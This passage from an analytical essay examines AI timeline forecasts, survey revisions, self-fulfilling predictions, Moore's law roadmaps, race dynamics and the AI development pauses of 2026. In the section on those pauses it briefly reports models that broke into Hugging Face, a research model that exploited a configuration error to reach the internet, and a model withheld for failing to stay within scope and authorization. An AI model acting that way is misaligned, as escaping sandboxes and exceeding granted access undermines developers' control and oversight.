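| Christiano | AI takeover | Closer to 10% than to 1% within a year | None |
| Kokotajlo | Software-only singularity | Over 50% within three years | None stated |
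| Erdil | Software-only singularity | 10–20% within three years | None stated |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| FRI's experts | AGI | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

These people are not all predicting the same event. FRI's panel counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human. Most of the panel must also agree that it exists. An AI system could replace every researcher at Anthropic and still fail that test because it does legal work poorly or costs too much.

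The different definitions don't explain the whole gap. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would easily meet the panel's standard of skill, though perhaps not its limit on cost. AI Futures gives this at least a 35% chance before 2028. The panel's median forecasts are an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a 25% chance that it does so by 2039. Multiplying those medians gives about a 20% chance by 2039. So AI Futures considers the harder milestone more likely within about a year than the typical expert considers the easier one within thirteen years.

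Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the same event over the same period, so their forecasts will be easier to compare. Christiano's warning will be hard to score because, if no takeover happens within a year, a 10% forecast and a 1% forecast get nearly the same score (0.01 and 0.0001). His forecast of superintelligence will be more informative.

Sceptics also have new data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI have published about work inside the companies. He calculates that their AI systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for flawed tasks. Estimates of this task length based on test scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

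A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts without refuting them. It equals about five doublings, which take less than two years if time horizons double every four months. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. Growth rates are the right kind of evidence for testing the forecasts, but a few months of data from one company can't establish a trend. The magazine Mother Jones reports that OpenAI also found only a small rise in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's.

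Some people who take fast timelines seriously think the reaction to METR's study went too far. Mowshowitz considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 possible but less likely than not, and worries that others now treat full superintelligence that year as their baseline.

### Do revisions follow the evidence?

A forecaster may revise a date because she has learned something or because she wants to avoid the embarrassment of missing the old one. A date that stays twenty years away doesn't prove that she is avoiding embarrassment. Suppose she thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, however long it has already taken. The chance that it doesn't arrive within 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about a half, so her median is always 20 years ahead. She would have named 1985 in 1965 and 2005 in 1985 without changing her yearly estimate. But by 2025 she would have waited 60 years.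 Her estimate implied only a one-in-eight chance of waiting that long, so she should suspect that 3.4% was too high for most of that time.

Surveys of AI researchers show a different pattern. AI Impacts has run four, asking when machines will have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results.

| Year of survey | Date for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
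|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the fall to 2047 reflected real progress or the old habit of placing AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The habit alone would have kept the last column steady and moved the dates later, but the dates moved 19 years earlier in eight years. The gap is now 18 years, which is within the habitual range, so the next surveys will be a better test. A forecast of 2048 from researchers in 2030 would be strong evidence of the habit.

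The survey dates are too unreliable to plan by. Only 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and those at the leading companies were probably under-represented. When the survey asked when machines could automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, which is 56 years later than the date for another question describing nearly the same state of affairs.

Revisions that always go in one direction suggest a different fault, which is reacting too slowly. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year has a reason to move it now, so her future revisions should be unpredictable. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, which suggests that they all had this fault. Mowshowitz thinks that many people responding to METR were likewise making up for an earlier failure to update, since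 the companies had already been describing their faster pace. He notes, for example, that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The dates moved slightly earlier again in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also admitted that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would, and added other methods. The project publishes its definitions, reasons and changes of mind, as people do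 when they are trying to follow the evidence.

Their November revision is less secure than its date suggests. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now infer from METR's report. Such an unexpected result is a reason to doubt the model as well as its dates, yet the February 2027 median comes from the few runs of that model that happened to match the result. The simple extrapolations don't have this problem, but they rely on some of the same recent data from Anthropic, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times.

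If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and no company has slowed down, the AI Futures forecast will have missed by its own definition. If companies do slow down, the forecast's condition isn't met and nobody can score it. The forecast should therefore specify beforehand how long a pause, and at how many companies, would count as substantial.

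## Does predicting a singularity help to bring it about?

Predictions can affect a technology, unlike an eclipse, because the people who build it can read them and act on them. The AI Futures forecast for 2027 holds only if companies don't deliberately slow down, so it depends partly on what people do after reading forecasts like it.

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his example, a rumour that a sound bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Popper called any influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". The name refers to the king whose parents abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped it come true.

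Predictions of powerful AI have attracted money and people. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind went to the Singularity Summit to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of their first backers. Warnings about AI have also drawn people in. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his career warning about AI, had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Fear of rivals also mattered. In a 2015 email to Musk, later published in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI later that year.

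A prediction can help itself along and still be too confident. Suppose an event has a 10% chance if nobody expects it and a 70% chance if everyone is certain of it, rising evenly in between. If people give it a probability of p, then

actual chance = 0.1 + 0.6p

If they say 90%, the actual chance is 64%. The only forecast that matches its own effect is 25%.

Predictions can also help to prevent what they predict. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Fears like his helped to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and about nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

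### Moore's law as a schedule

Moore's law is the best-documented case of a technological prediction that influenced its own outcome. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and extended the trend for ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. At that point the law was an extrapolation that no company had to follow.

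But chipmakers had a coordination problem. A new generation of chips requires new machines for printing the circuits, new chemicals and new design software, mostly from different companies. A printing machine that is ready three years before the chemicals it needs earns nothing until they arrive. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, began bringing these companies together to write a common plan. By 1999 the plan had become an international roadmap, with partners in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

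The roadmaps covered about the next fifteen years. For each date, they listed how small the features on a chip should be and what each tool and material would have to achieve. They marked a requirement in red if nobody yet knew how to meet it in a factory, which gave researchers a list of problems with deadlines. Moore said in 1996 that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

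Companies also tried to beat the schedule. The 1994 edition predicted chips with 130-nanometre features in 2004, but the industry reached that size in 2001. Each company could use the published dates to estimate when its rivals would be ready, and so how soon it had to be ready to beat them.

The roadmaps didn't start the trend, which was almost thirty years old when the companies wrote the first one. The pace also changed little afterwards. Transistor counts doubled every 2.1 years between Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 in 1971, and its Pentium, which had 3.1 million in 1993. They doubled every 1.9 years between the Pentium and a large Intel server chip of 2014, which had about 5.6 billion. The difference is small enough that the choice of chips could account for it. The roadmaps may still have prevented a slowdown, because each doubling took more research than the last and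 companies had to be willing to pay for it. Measuring that effect would require a similar industry that had no roadmap.

A shared target also couldn't overcome physical limits. The 2001 edition projected that processors would run at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010. They ran at about 3 or 4, because faster chips overheated. The last edition came out in 2016, when only a few companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips.

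Part of the price trend that Kurzweil extrapolated therefore came from an industry following a plan. To extend such a trend, a forecaster needs reasons to think that the companies will remain willing and able to follow the plan.

### Vinge's argument from competition

In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government fears it. Every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage, he wrote, that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Fisher and Severini note that this was a new argument for him. They suggest adding a "competition explosion" to the explosions of intelligence and speed that Chalmers distinguished.

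People still make this argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes someone from the US Treasury: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

The strength of the argument depends on what a company or country gains by racing when its rival does not. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of two rivals, on an invented scale.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
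|---|---|---|
| You pause | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 5 | 2 |

Each AI lab gains more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 2 each, although both would get 4 by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a comparison Axios makes in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The usual solution is an enforceable agreement.

Now suppose you think you might lose control of your own AI, so that racing alone is worth only 3. If q is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Pausing is better if q is above two-thirds, so in this version your choice depends on what you believe about the rival. If each side is convinced that the other will never pause, both race, which confirms both beliefs.

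Vinge's argument therefore holds only if the prize is large and the rivals can build the technology, value winning more than they fear an accident, and can't check on each other. Nuclear weapons offered a huge military advantage, yet most of the countries that could have built them chose not to. But inspectors can look for enriched uranium more easily than for a training run, and the countries that already had the weapons kept them. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown might be harder for companies and countries to agree on than nuclear limits were for the Cold War powers.

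Fisher and Severini reverse Vinge's argument, concluding that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. The size of the prize in the table depends on what competitors believe, since a company that thinks superintelligence is impossible has no reason to race for it. Fisher and Severini hope that an honest view of the uncertainty will leave governments and companies more room to choose.

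### Belief or ordinary demand?

Fisher and Severini don't test this conclusion against the obvious alternative, that companies build better AI because customers pay for it. The two explanations overlap, because a company that builds a data centre is always betting on future sales. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether companies spend more than they would if they expected only useful software.

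| Observation | If belief in superintelligence drives spending | If ordinary demand drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales disappoint, but the outlook for superintelligence stays the same | Spending holds up | Spending falls |
| Convincing evidence puts superintelligence decades away, but sales stay the same | Spending falls | Spending holds up |
| A research project has no likely product | Companies may fund it anyway | Companies drop it |

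Board minutes and letters to investors would also help if they recorded the reasons for spending at the time. A company's response to a rival's pause is a poorer test, because the company would have reason to continue whether it wanted to reach superintelligence first or to gain more customers.

Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey of AI researchers in which those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. One would expect this if the belief encourages faster development. But these researchers also saw more benefits than risks, so enthusiasm for the technology could explain both the belief and the support for speed.

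The companies' history suggests that belief in superintelligence was probably indispensable at the start and matters less now. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and had no commercial product until 2020, so sales cannot have paid for its early work. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $100 billion a year. If every investor stopped believing in superintelligence, the companies would lose some funding, but they would still have customers who wanted better models. Belief could still determine how much they spend on the largest training runs. Mother Jones notes that recent gains have come with huge infusions of money and computing power that may not continue.

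### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its work twice in 2026, which suggests that competition does not make the course of AI unalterable. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some aspects of training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

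In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments and repaired the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

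OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, saying it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

These decisions show that a company can stop while its rivals continue, but they hardly changed any forecast. If time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for eleven days lowers the time horizon on any later date by about 6%. OpenAI was also fixing its own security, not trying to slow the field. When it announced the summer measures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of urgency and of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging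 Face* (2026).

Governments have intervened as well. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities (Fortune, 2026). Both interventions restricted who could use a model, which is easier than stopping a company from training another.

Many people who work on AI want the means to control how fast it advances. In July, researchers at several leading companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune, it says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of progress deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter does not call for a slowdown, but Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, said that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

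In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This was probably the survey that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October, in which 39.2% wanted to slow development, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*).

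In total, 54.9% wanted to slow or suspend development, but only 103 people took part. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points, so the true share could be below half. More respondents named deliberate misuse by people as the greatest risk of the next ten years (37.9%) than named AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend (20.4%). Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough. Respondents could therefore want slower development without expecting a singularity soon.

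The American public seems to agree with the researchers, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll in which people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. President Trump, however, emphasises winning the race with China and has chosen a voluntary arrangement in which developers let intelligence agencies examine models before release, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). China calls the push to pace the frontier a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the danger of an AI takeover and worries more about a few companies controlling the technology.

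### Forecasts that depend on policy

The AI Futures Project, which made the 2027 forecast, also proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. The forecast and the proposal are consistent because they assume different policies.

A forecaster who wants a single probability has to combine the two cases. Suppose she gives the singularity a 60% chance by 2035 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall probability is

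0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

If her forecast then alarms governments enough to raise the chance of a slowdown to 60%, the probability falls to 30%, even though she was right about both cases. Someone who sees only the first figure may think she exaggerated. She can avoid this by publishing all three estimates.

Calling the singularity inevitable is a much stronger claim. If a slowdown had a 30% chance, and the singularity were certain to happen by 2035 without one, an overall probability of 99% would still require a 97% chance that it happens by 2035 despite a slowdown. Anyone who calls it inevitable is predicting that governments won't try to stop it or will fail if they do, and evidence about chips and algorithms alone can't establish that.

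Defenders of inevitability can drop the date and say that no pause will last. A pause with a 5% chance of breaking down each year has an 8% chance of lasting fifty years, while one with a 0.5% chance each year has a 78% chance of lasting that long. The actual risk depends on whether governments can inspect one another's data centres, how cheaply others could train a dangerous model in secret, and whether the public keeps supporting the restrictions.
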